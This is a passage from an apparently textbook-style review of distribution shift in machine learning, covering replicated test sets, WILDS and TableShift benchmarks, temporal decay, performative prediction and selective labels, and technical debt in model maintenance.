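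Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is at most one point. That leaves overfitting to the old test set, or a difference between the old and new images. One model's results can't separate these two causes, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models had been tuned more against the old test images, so if overfitting were the cause, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points.

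Recht and colleagues found a more likely cause in how people select images. ImageNet's builders had shown candidate images to paid online workers and asked which ones contained a given object, such as a throne. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from one pool of candidates and checked them all by hand for wrong labels. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the selection frequencies of the original images, and by 3.2 points on the set of images that at least 70% of workers had picked. It rose by 2.1 points on the set of most frequently picked images, so changing the selection rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

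Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then showed that the matched images weren't properly matched. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. In a hypothetical example, 80% of the Flickr candidates are hard images, which half of workers would pick, and 20% are easy ones, which 80% would pick. In ImageNet, which its builders had already filtered, only 10% are hard. Among the ImageNet images that exactly eight out of ten workers picked, almost all are easy, and the true selection frequency averages 80%. Among the Flickr candidates with the same score, more than a third are hard images that happened to do well, so the average is 69% and the new images are harder overall than the ImageNet images they were matched to.

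Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The drop was real, but it occurred mostly because the new images were also harder for people to recognise. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that models fail on new images of the same kind.

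### What reuse of a test set costs

Machine-learning competitions provide cleaner evidence on the effect of reusing test sets. On the platform Kaggle, competitors see their scores on a public part of the test set during the contest, but see their scores on a private part only at the end. Kaggle normally divides the cases at random, so both parts come from the same distribution. A systematic difference between the two scores therefore suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the scores in 120 competitions. Even among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one point of accuracy. The exceptions had unusual test sets. One had a public part of only 90 cases, and another had about 4,000 cases from only seven people, which violates the independence assumption of the Hoeffding guarantee.

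*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of tuning models on the test set, which textbooks forbid. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best combination once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same model in almost half the runs. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on the image tasks by about half of the standard deviation between runs. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set, but a model tuned this way had an unfair advantage over one tuned on the validation set.

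Thirty random combinations are a much milder test than ten years of research, but the Kaggle contests, some with more than 20,000 submissions, gave similar results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches for good settings in earlier studies and also found no harm from over-searching in about 60% of them. When the test set is large, reuse therefore usually accounts for a loss of about one point, and a developer who sees a ten-point loss in use should look for another cause.

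### Benchmarks of real shifts

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) looked for large shifts, whereas Recht and colleagues had tried to avoid any shift. *WILDS* contains ten datasets in which the data come from different hospitals, cameras, countries or users. In one, a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another. The table shows seven of the ten datasets, with percentage scores for models trained in the ordinary way. The last column gives the best score from any of three training methods meant to withstand shift.

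| Task | What differs | Score without shift | Score under shift | Best of three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animal species in photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Activity of molecules | Molecular scaffold | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Land use from satellites | Year, and worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Completing program code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
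| Toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Star ratings of reviews | Reviewer at 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |

(The scores are accuracies, except that the species task uses an F1 score averaged over species and the molecule task uses average precision.)

#### Choosing the comparison

The size of a loss depends on the score used as the baseline. Comparing a model's score on held-out cases from P with its score on cases from Q can overstate the loss caused by the shift, because Q may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Heads are harder to tell apart where wheat grows densely. If the North American fields were denser, even a model trained on them would score lower there, and the loss attributed to the shift would include this extra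 difficulty.

Testing models with different training data on the same images separates the effect of shift from the difficulty of the images. Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat model on a mixture that included North American fields and tested both models on North American images. The model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the other scored 49.6%, so the loss of nearly 14 points isn't due to harder fields. For the tumour slides, they compared scores on slides from the training hospitals with scores on slides from a new hospital, so some of the 22.9-point loss could come from harder slides at the new hospital. Scores at the new hospital also varied a lot between retrained copies of the model, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

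The last two rows of the table compare an average with a bad case. The toxicity model classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% for the worst group. This gap matters a great deal to the people in that group, but it isn't a loss from shift to new groups, because the training data included comments about every group. For the reviewers, part of the gap is probably chance. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer and each supplied 50 reviews, its measured accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still be about 64%.

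Koh and colleagues also chose their datasets because models did badly on them. They left out several others after finding that the shift caused no appreciable loss. These included datasets for recognising objects from a car in different places, and for judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews across product categories and years and of Yelp reviews across users and years. WILDS shows that real shifts can reduce performance by 20 points, but not how likely a loss of that size is, because its average excludes the shifts that did little harm.

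### Losses on tabular data

Banks, hospitals and governments mostly keep their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use such data and tested 19 methods on them. The median loss for the best ordinary model on each task was 5.1 points. A model that predicts whether people earn more than $56,000 lost 1.25 points in a new region of the United States, while one that predicts whether a pupil will get the next question right lost 34.5 points in new schools. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant loss, so the typical loss over all tabular tasks is likely to be smaller.

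The loss was closely related to changes in how often the outcome occurs. A model's accuracy on P and the change in the outcome's frequency together accounted for 99% of the variation in its accuracy on Q. This may be partly because Gardner and colleagues compared cases from P with cases from Q. For example, a model that approves everybody is 80% accurate where 80% of borrowers repay and 60% accurate where 60% do, though it hasn't become any worse at judging borrowers. Training methods designed for label shift didn't reduce the losses, possibly because Gardner and colleagues gave them no information about Q, not even unlabelled cases, which ruled out the prior correction described earlier.

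A strong link with outcome frequency doesn't show that label shift is the cause, because P(X|Y) may also have changed. Another benchmark, WhyShift (2023), was designed to measure which part of the distribution changes. It compared 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift. The WhyShift paper also warns that findings about methods from covariate shifts may not hold when P(Y|X) changes.

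*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes such changes to missing variables. Two nurses of the same age and education may earn different salaries in two states because of local rents or union agreements, and the table has no column for either. In vision, the inputs usually change while the right answer for each input stays the same, since people in both states would agree on whether a photograph shows a cat. If this is right, reweighting old cases will often fail on tables, and a bank that moves into a new region needs new labels or better columns. Much of the evidence comes from American survey data, however, so the proportions may differ for a factory or a hospital.

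### Accuracy on the line

In both the rebuilt test sets and TableShift, models that scored higher on P also tended to score higher on Q, with a correlation of 0.81 in TableShift. Miller and colleagues named this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They found it for many kinds of image model and many shifts, including the satellite and wildlife tasks from WILDS, but it was weaker for the tumour slides.

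The line is straightest when one converts accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability Φ. On this scale an accuracy of 50% is 0, 84% is about 1 and 98% is about 2. Recht and colleagues give a simple model that would produce a straight line. Every image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives

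$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

On any fixed test set, a classifier's probit-transformed accuracy is a linear function of its skill, so its transformed accuracy on one test set is also a linear function of its transformed accuracy on another. If only the average difficulty rises, every classifier's transformed accuracy falls by the same amount.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. The weakest model fell from 85.6% to 73.1% and the strongest from 98.4% to 95.5%, losses of 12.5 and 2.9 points. On the probit scale, each lost 0.45. If all the new images were somewhat harder, a strong model would lose fewer points because it classifies fewer images correctly by only a narrow margin. The strongest model's smaller loss, which Recht and colleagues read as greater robustness, therefore doesn't require that explanation.

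This helps a buyer who has to choose between models without labels from Q. When scores on P differ by several points, the higher-scoring model is usually better after a shift too. The buyer still can't predict its accuracy on Q, because the position of the line depends on the shift, and finding it takes labelled cases from Q.

#### Whether the benchmarks are the right ones

Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that a benchmark with this pattern is a poor test of whether models rely on shortcuts. In the earlier hospital-token example, the model that used the token did better than the one that used the shadow on the lung, except at a hospital where the token misled. A benchmark can reveal the benefit of ignoring the token only if it includes such a hospital. Because accuracies on P and Q rise together in most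 popular benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks contain no shift that reverses the models' ranking in this way.

Their argument is convincing for anyone testing a method for removing shortcuts, but a buyer has less reason to fault the benchmarks. WILDS uses data from real hospitals and cameras, and a buyer would want to know if shortcuts mostly keep working there. But a buyer can learn little from an average over ordinary shifts about the rare shift in which a shortcut reverses, which may do the most harm.

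### Tests of the remedies

The remedies for shift have done badly in these benchmarks. Koh and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimisation, invariant risk minimisation and CORAL, which pushes a network to give its internal features the same averages and correlations in every training environment. In the table above, even the best of the three clearly beat ordinary training on only one task, the toxic comments. Invariant risk minimisation cut the score on the species task from 31.0 to 15.1.

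The toxic-comment task is also the one that best fits the assumptions of group distributionally robust optimisation, the method that did best on it, because the training data include every group. The method substantially raised accuracy for the worst group, from 56.0% to 70.0%, but this is still far below the 92.2% average for ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They suspected that new methods looked good partly because their inventors had tuned them more than the ordinary method they were compared with, so they tuned all the methods in the same way on seven image datasets. No method beat ordinary training by more than about a point on average. In TableShift, methods for resisting shift reduced the gap between P and Q, but lowered accuracy on P in doing so. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%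 on P and stays at 68% on Q, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 2 without any improvement on Q.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the advice to predict an outcome from its causes. On 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they sorted the columns by whether they plausibly caused the outcome. Models that used every column were more accurate than models restricted to the causes, on both the old distribution and the new one. The causal models did not lose fewer points of accuracy between the two. Jeanselme and colleagues also found that discarding a pattern because it might change made a model transfer worse between weekday and weekend patients.

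One can defend the causal approach in two ways. Nastl and Hardt had to judge for themselves which columns were causes, and a table that leaves out important causes isn't a fair test of the approach. Salaudeen and colleagues' objection to the benchmarks also applies. Both points are fair, but a developer who drops a predictive column for fear of a shift will usually lose accuracy, and should have a specific reason to expect the column to fail.

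### Loss over time

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues found that performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset they tested. They trained four standard types of model on past data from each of 32 datasets in healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They then left the models unchanged and compared their later errors with their errors just after training.

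The 91% figure is the share of pairs that got worse, whether or not the loss would have mattered to a user, so it doesn't show that 91% of deployed systems fail. A forecast of hospital arrivals whose typical error grows from 10 patients to 11 has degraded, but the hospital may not need to change anything. Many organisations also retrain their models, while the experiment measures what happens without retraining.

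The 128 pairs also make the evidence look broader than it is. Four models trained on the same data will often decline together when the data change, so the pairs may amount to little more than 32 separate observations. With 29 of 32 datasets showing a decline, a 95% confidence interval for the share that decline would run from 75% to 98%, assuming the datasets are a random sample of the uses one cares about. The study is good evidence that a model will usually get somewhat worse if nobody updates it, but one has to look at the particular application to learn how fast and by how much.

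Davis and colleagues, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), trained seven kinds of model on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate over time, and all of them increasingly overestimated the risk.

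A falling rate of kidney injury would produce this pattern. If the odds of injury halve for everyone, the patients' ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of about 5%. A hospital that treats everyone above 10% would then treat many patients who no longer need it. Whether the model has decayed depends on how it is used. A ward that gives extra attention to its 20 riskiest patients would still select the same people, but any ward that acts on the predicted probabilities would need to correct them.

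Models also lost little performance over time on the Amazon and Yelp reviews that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS. The way people praise products seems to change slowly. The passage of time harms a model's performance only if the data change, so a model's age in months is a poor guide to whether it needs replacing.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these measurements used models trained on one fairly narrow dataset. Developers now often start from a large model pretrained on much of the web, and these models do better on many of the older tests of shift. Researchers disagree about whether they generalise better or whether their training data simply covers more cases.

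CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions, became known for recognising objects in drawings and paintings almost as well as in photographs, which older image models couldn't do. But a web-scale training set contains plenty of drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) tests whether this exposure explains CLIP's performance. The researchers sorted a large collection of web images into photographs and artistic renditions, and trained CLIP models on one kind at a time. Much of the ability to handle the other kind disappeared. The researchers conclude that training on the web creates an illusion of generalising to new domains, because few of the domains are new to the model.

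This kind of breadth still helps users. A model trained on drawings works on drawings because the developer has widened P to cover more of Q. But the advantage is limited to the kinds of data found on the web. Scans from a particular hospital's machines and the loan records of a particular bank are mostly not public, and a good score on public images of another style is weak evidence of how a model will perform on them.

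Pretraining can also reduce the labelled data needed to adapt to a shift. The 2024 paper on tabular shifts turned each row of a table into text, passed it through a language model and used the resulting numbers as inputs to a smaller classifier. Its tests covered 7,650 pairs of places in American survey data. These inputs alone didn't consistently reduce the performance loss in a new place, which is unsurprising if the table lacks local facts. But the classifiers adapted well with as few as 32 labelled cases from the new place, which a bank entering a new region could collect far sooner than a new training set.

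Measurements of performance under shift are harder to trust when a model was trained on much of the web, because its training data may have included the test cases. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) accepts that reusing test sets did surprisingly little harm to older benchmarks, but treats leakage as the most serious problem in evaluating generative models. The best protection is a test set that didn't exist when the model was trained. Recht and colleagues' method of collecting new test cases would therefore suit today's models well, provided the collectors measure how hard the new cases are for people.

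## Predictions that change what they predict

Most of the shifts described so far had causes outside the model, such as a new camera or a move to another region. A model can also cause a shift. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and its traffic gets heavier. Researchers use the term performativity for the effect of predictions on the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning by letting the distribution of data at deployment depend on the deployed model.

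In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still be correct, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose a forecast that a candidate will get a share p of the vote leads to her getting a share R(p). If R is continuous, then R(p) = p for some p between 0 and 1, and a published forecast of that share comes true. A developer still has to find such a forecast, and it may not be the best one to publish.

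### Stable models and best models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and Q(θ) for the deployment distribution that results from using that model. Its performative risk is its risk on the distribution it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}\big(\theta,\, Q(\theta)\big)$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model is the best one for the distribution that it produces itself:

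$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}\big(\theta, Q(\theta)\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}\big(\theta, Q(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big)$$

A developer can check for stability by collecting data while the model is in use and seeing whether retraining on those data improves the model. Optimality is harder to check, because the data don't show what would have happened under a different model.

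Suppose a model predicts a single number, and the average outcome is 10 plus half the prediction. Under squared loss, the best prediction for any fixed set of outcomes is their average. Before there is a model, outcomes average 10, so the first model predicts 10. Outcomes then average 15, so the retrained model predicts 15, and the next one predicts 17.5. Each retraining halves the distance to 20, where the predictions settle because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

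Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the distribution moves per unit change in the parameters, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is ½ and both γ and β are 2, so each retraining halves the distance. If the average outcome were 10 plus twice the prediction, the predictions would run 10, 30, 70 and keep growing. If it were 30 minus the prediction, a prediction of 10 would produce an average of 20, and retraining on that would bring the average back to 10. The predictions would alternate between 10 and 20 forever, although a prediction of 15 would have been right.

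The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is violated.

In the example that settles at 20, the stable prediction is also the best one, as long as the spread of the outcomes doesn't depend on the prediction. The two differ in a second example, which uses the formulas from Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin case. Half of a video site's visitors belong to a group in which 70% would click on a video, and the other half to a group in which 30% would. The site shows the video more prominently to people it expects to click. For each percentage point the prediction is above or below 50%, the true chance of a click rises or falls by a fifth of a point.

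Predictions of 75% and 25% are stable, because 70 plus a fifth of 25 is 75. Their average squared error is 0.1875. If the site instead predicts 83.3% and 16.7%, the true rates become 76.7% and 23.3%. Each prediction is now almost seven points off, but the average squared error falls to 0.1833, because the more extreme click rates make individual clicks easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning from the data as they are. Steering lowers the site's error without making the videos better for visitors.

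Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak. If the loss is strongly convex and changes at a limited rate with the data, the distance between the models is at most a multiple of ε/γ. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that a stable model can still have a much higher performative risk than the optimal one, and they develop methods that minimise this risk directly. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) bounds the gap between training and test performance when predictions affect the sample, the whole population or both. Grote and colleagues caution that methods for predicting shifts caused by predictions, or for finding stable points, are proven to work only under stylised conditions.

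### Predictions that trigger an action

Q(θ) covers every way a model can affect its cases, but a developer needs to know which one applies. In medicine, a warning often leads to treatment, and the treatment changes the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that warns clinicians when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours, so that they can give fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and treatment halves that risk. Only about 20 develop low blood pressure, so the model seems to overestimate the risk twofold, even though about 40 would have developed it without the warning.

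Acting on a prediction can also produce the predicted outcome. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Retraining on treated patients can undo the benefit of a warning. If a group's risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and clinicians treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, a model trained on the treated patients' outcomes will predict 20%, and clinicians will stop treating them. Their risk then returns to 40%, the next model predicts 40%, and clinicians resume treatment. Simon's argument that some prediction will match the outcome it produces doesn't apply here, because it requires the outcome to vary continuously with the prediction, and this outcome jumps at the 30% threshold.

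Scotland's health service faces a version of this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, when researchers came to deploy the fourth version, GPs could already see the third and might act on it. If GPs had prevented some admissions, a model trained on the resulting records would underestimate the risk for the patients they had helped.

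### Predictions that decide which outcomes are recorded

When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, it sees repayments only from the applicants it approves, so it can use only those repayments for retraining. This problem, known as selective labels, can arise even if applicants' behaviour does not change.

Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. Its model puts seasonal workers at 20%, but their true rate is 8%. The bank lends to none of them, so it never collects the repayments that would correct the mistake. If the model had put another group, whose true rate was 15%, at 5%, the bank would have found out as the loans failed. Retraining therefore corrects optimistic errors but leaves pessimistic ones in place. The model is also stable, since none of the data the bank collects contradict it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo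 chambers for this reason.

The bank can discover its model's error by lending to some applicants whom the model would refuse. If it lends to 500 seasonal workers, it should see about 40 defaults, far fewer than the 100 that the model predicts. The cost of this information is the money the bank loses on those 40 loans.

Predictive policing, in which a model uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, can have the same problem. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and each of ten patrols records ten crimes wherever it works. By chance, the old records show slightly more crime in the first district, so the police send eight patrols there and two to the second. The next month's records show 80 crimes in the first district and 20 in the second, which seems to confirm a difference that doesn't exist. As Perdomo and colleagues note, patrols may also deter crime. Real crime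 could fall in the first district even as its recorded crime rises.

### People who adapt to the model

Spammers and fraudsters study what gets through and change their behaviour. If a spam filter blocks messages containing the word "free", spammers stop using it. In the next round of training data the word no longer predicts spam, so a retrained filter ignores it, and spammers can start using it again. Developers can break this cycle by keeping some of the old messages in the training data, but this doesn't stop spammers from finding new words.

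Researchers call the general problem strategic classification and model it as a game in which an institution publishes a rule and people then change their features if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. The performatively optimal model is the institution's best move, given how people will respond. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with a credit-scoring dataset. Applicants could change features such as the number of open credit lines, but not their age, and the researchers varied how hard it was to make changes. The applicants were based on real records, but the researchers chose the rule for how the applicants would respond.

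Another assumption in the simulation is that altering a feature never affects whether someone defaults. This is reasonable for a fraudster who splits one large payment into several small ones. It may be wrong for a borrower who pays off a debt to improve her score, because she may become more likely to repay the next loan. A bank that treated every such change as manipulation would then underestimate her chance of repaying.

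People can also adapt to predictions outside commerce. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* argues that when governments act on forecasts of violence, rebels may move to avoid detection, so the forecasts can become misleading.

### Harmful models that look accurate

When clinicians act on predictions, accuracy after deployment can be a misleading measure of whether the model helps. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to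 radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without treatment. Of the other half, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. Before deployment, when the second group is treated, the model's AUC for predicting survival is 0.60. After deployment, when that group is no longer treated, the AUC rises to 0.71. The 100 extra deaths widen the survival gap between the two groups, which makes survival easier to predict.

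Conversely, a useful model can appear to get worse when people act on its predictions. Suppose 500 people have a 10% risk of a heart attack and 500 have a 30% risk, and nobody receives preventive treatment. A model identifies the second group, and doctors treat them, halving their risk to 15%. This prevents 75 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

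van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations for a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors used to treat either everyone or no one and now treat only one group. Since treatment changes for only one group, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes got better or worse.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
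|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table holds only if the mix of the two groups stays the same, and a hospital also has to rule out other causes of a change in outcomes. If a new scanner or a new strain of a disease lowers the AUC, a hospital using the table could judge a harmful model to be beneficial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to work out whether a model already in use did harm. For new models, they recommend a randomised trial in which some caregivers get the model and others don't.

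They also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatments. The heart model predicted a 30% risk, and treatment reduced it to 15%. The model would have stayed calibrated if 30% of the group had still had heart attacks, but that would have meant that doctors hadn't changed their treatment or that the treatment hadn't worked. The result doesn't apply to other uses, such as planning hospital beds, where a model can help without changing patients' outcomes. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

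#### Recovering the model's true performance

In a 2026 preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated how much a successful model's measured performance can fall. When alerts made treatment 16 percentage points more common, the model was as good as before, but the measured share of its alerts that were correct was about 65% too low in relative terms, and the measured share of adverse outcomes that it caught was about 40% too low.

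They correct these figures by adding back the outcomes that treatment prevented. If a model flags 100 patients and 20 have the outcome, 20% of its alerts seem correct. If treatment prompted by the alerts prevented another 20, the true figure is 40%. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it depends on knowing how many outcomes treatment prevented. Estimating that from hospital records requires data on every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that none is missing. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would avoid the problem, but may be unethical once doctors rely on them.

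### Effects measured in practice

The evidence for these mechanisms is stronger than the evidence for the size of their effects. Perdomo and colleagues simulated their loan applicants, and Ansari and colleagues simulated their treatments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, though in their numerical experiments harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects.

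*Performative Power* (2022) draws on a 2015 study in which Narayanan and Kalyanam used observational data to estimate how a search ad's position affects its clicks. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing to a baseline of 0.0233, an increase of 21%. A platform that ranks ads by predicted clicks therefore causes some of the clicks it predicts. The estimate covers only the effect of position, not how much a prediction error would grow over repeated retraining.

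*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial at the University Hospital of Zurich that found no effect from phoning patients at high risk of missing MRI appointments. A model predicted which patients would miss their appointments, and a member of staff phoned some of those at high risk. Of the 274 patients in the group to be called, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of the 460 in the control group. Only 158 of the 274 answered the phone. They missed fewer appointments than those who didn't answer (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer the phone may be more likely to turn up anyway.

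The trial can't rule out a modest effect, because the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points. Assignment was also only partly random, since high-risk patients on days without calls went straight into the control group. But even a large effect on the patients called would hardly have changed the department's data. Halving their rate of missed appointments would have prevented about 30 missed appointments over nine months, a period in which the department would have had roughly 4,000 appointments at the previous year's pace.

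Before the trial, McMahon and colleagues ran the model for 13 months without acting on its predictions. Its AUC was 0.61, down from 0.65 on the validation data, a fall that performativity can't explain. They attribute part of it to changes in the types of appointment and the reasons recorded for them.

Effects on a whole society are harder to measure, because nobody can withhold a public forecast from a random half of the population. *Performative paternalism* discusses Covid-19 models whose forecasts turned out inaccurate, perhaps partly because people changed their behaviour in response. It reports van Basshuysen and colleagues' argument that such inaccuracy can be a virtue if the forecasts helped reduce infections. That defence needs an estimate of what would have happened without the forecasts, because a model that was simply wrong would look much the same.

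#### Are the effects too small to matter?

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Retraining quickly corrects for the effect when it is small, which gives some support to the objection that it is usually too small to matter. Suppose the average outcome is 10 plus a tenth of the prediction. The first model predicts 10, and outcomes average 11. The second predicts 11, and outcomes average 11.1. Retraining once removes nearly all the error, even if the developer doesn't know that the model caused it. Retraining is much slower when the effect is strong. If the average outcome is 10 plus nine-tenths of the prediction, predictions match average outcomes only at 100, and the tenth model still predicts only 65.

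The feedback is strong when many people act on the predictions and their actions have large effects. A reminder that reaches 158 patients has little influence, but the order of results on a search page affects everyone who uses it. In medicine, developers can't rely on the effects being small, because most clinical warnings are meant to change outcomes. If the Zurich calls didn't change the data, it was because they didn't noticeably improve attendance. Selective labels are an exception, since the bank's mistake about seasonal workers persists even if its decisions don't change how anyone behaves.

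## How organisations build and maintain models

In *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, Huyen (2022) retells an executive's story about a company that hired consultants to build a model that predicted how much of each grocery item it would need the following week. The model worked well at first. A year later, it was overestimating demand for some items, which expired on the shelf, and underestimating demand for others, which sold out. Staff corrected the predictions by hand until the predictions became too poor to use. The company had nobody who could update the model.

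Demand had probably changed, so this looks like distribution shift, but the company could also have budgeted for maintenance from the start with the same model and the same customers. A cause of failure is organisational if it is a practice, incentive or division of labour that could have been different with the same model and the same world. Some practices, such as the choice of training data, shape the model itself. For those, "the same model" has to mean the same learning method.

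After almost any failure, someone can think of a check that would have prevented it. An organisational explanation is therefore informative only if it identifies a specific practice that people could have adopted with the knowledge and money they had, and shows how that practice would have changed the result.

### Technical debt

Programmers use the term technical debt, which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, for the extra work that working quickly now creates later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) applied the term to machine learning. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues found that teams could develop and launch a model fairly quickly and cheaply, but that maintaining it was difficult and expensive. Engineers can usually divide ordinary software into parts and change each one separately, but this is much harder with a model because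 how it learns to use each input depends on all the others.

Changing one input to a model can change how much the model relies on the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a bank's model estimates borrowers' wealth from two figures, one from the application form and one from a credit agency. The errors in the two figures are unrelated, and each is typically as large as the real differences in wealth between borrowers. The best formula then gives each figure a weight of 1/3 and gives the remaining 1/3 to the average borrower's wealth. If the team that handles the forms halves the typical error in its figure, retraining raises that figure's weight to 2/3 and lowers the agency's to 1/6. The model now relies on the agency's figure half as much as before, even though that figure hasn't changed, so any earlier test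 of its value is out of date.

Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. For example, a shop might average two sales forecasts, each with a typical error of 10 units. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average has a typical error of 7.1 units. If an engineer then replaces one forecast with another whose typical error is only 9 units, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the remaining forecast, the typical error of the average rises to 9.0 units.

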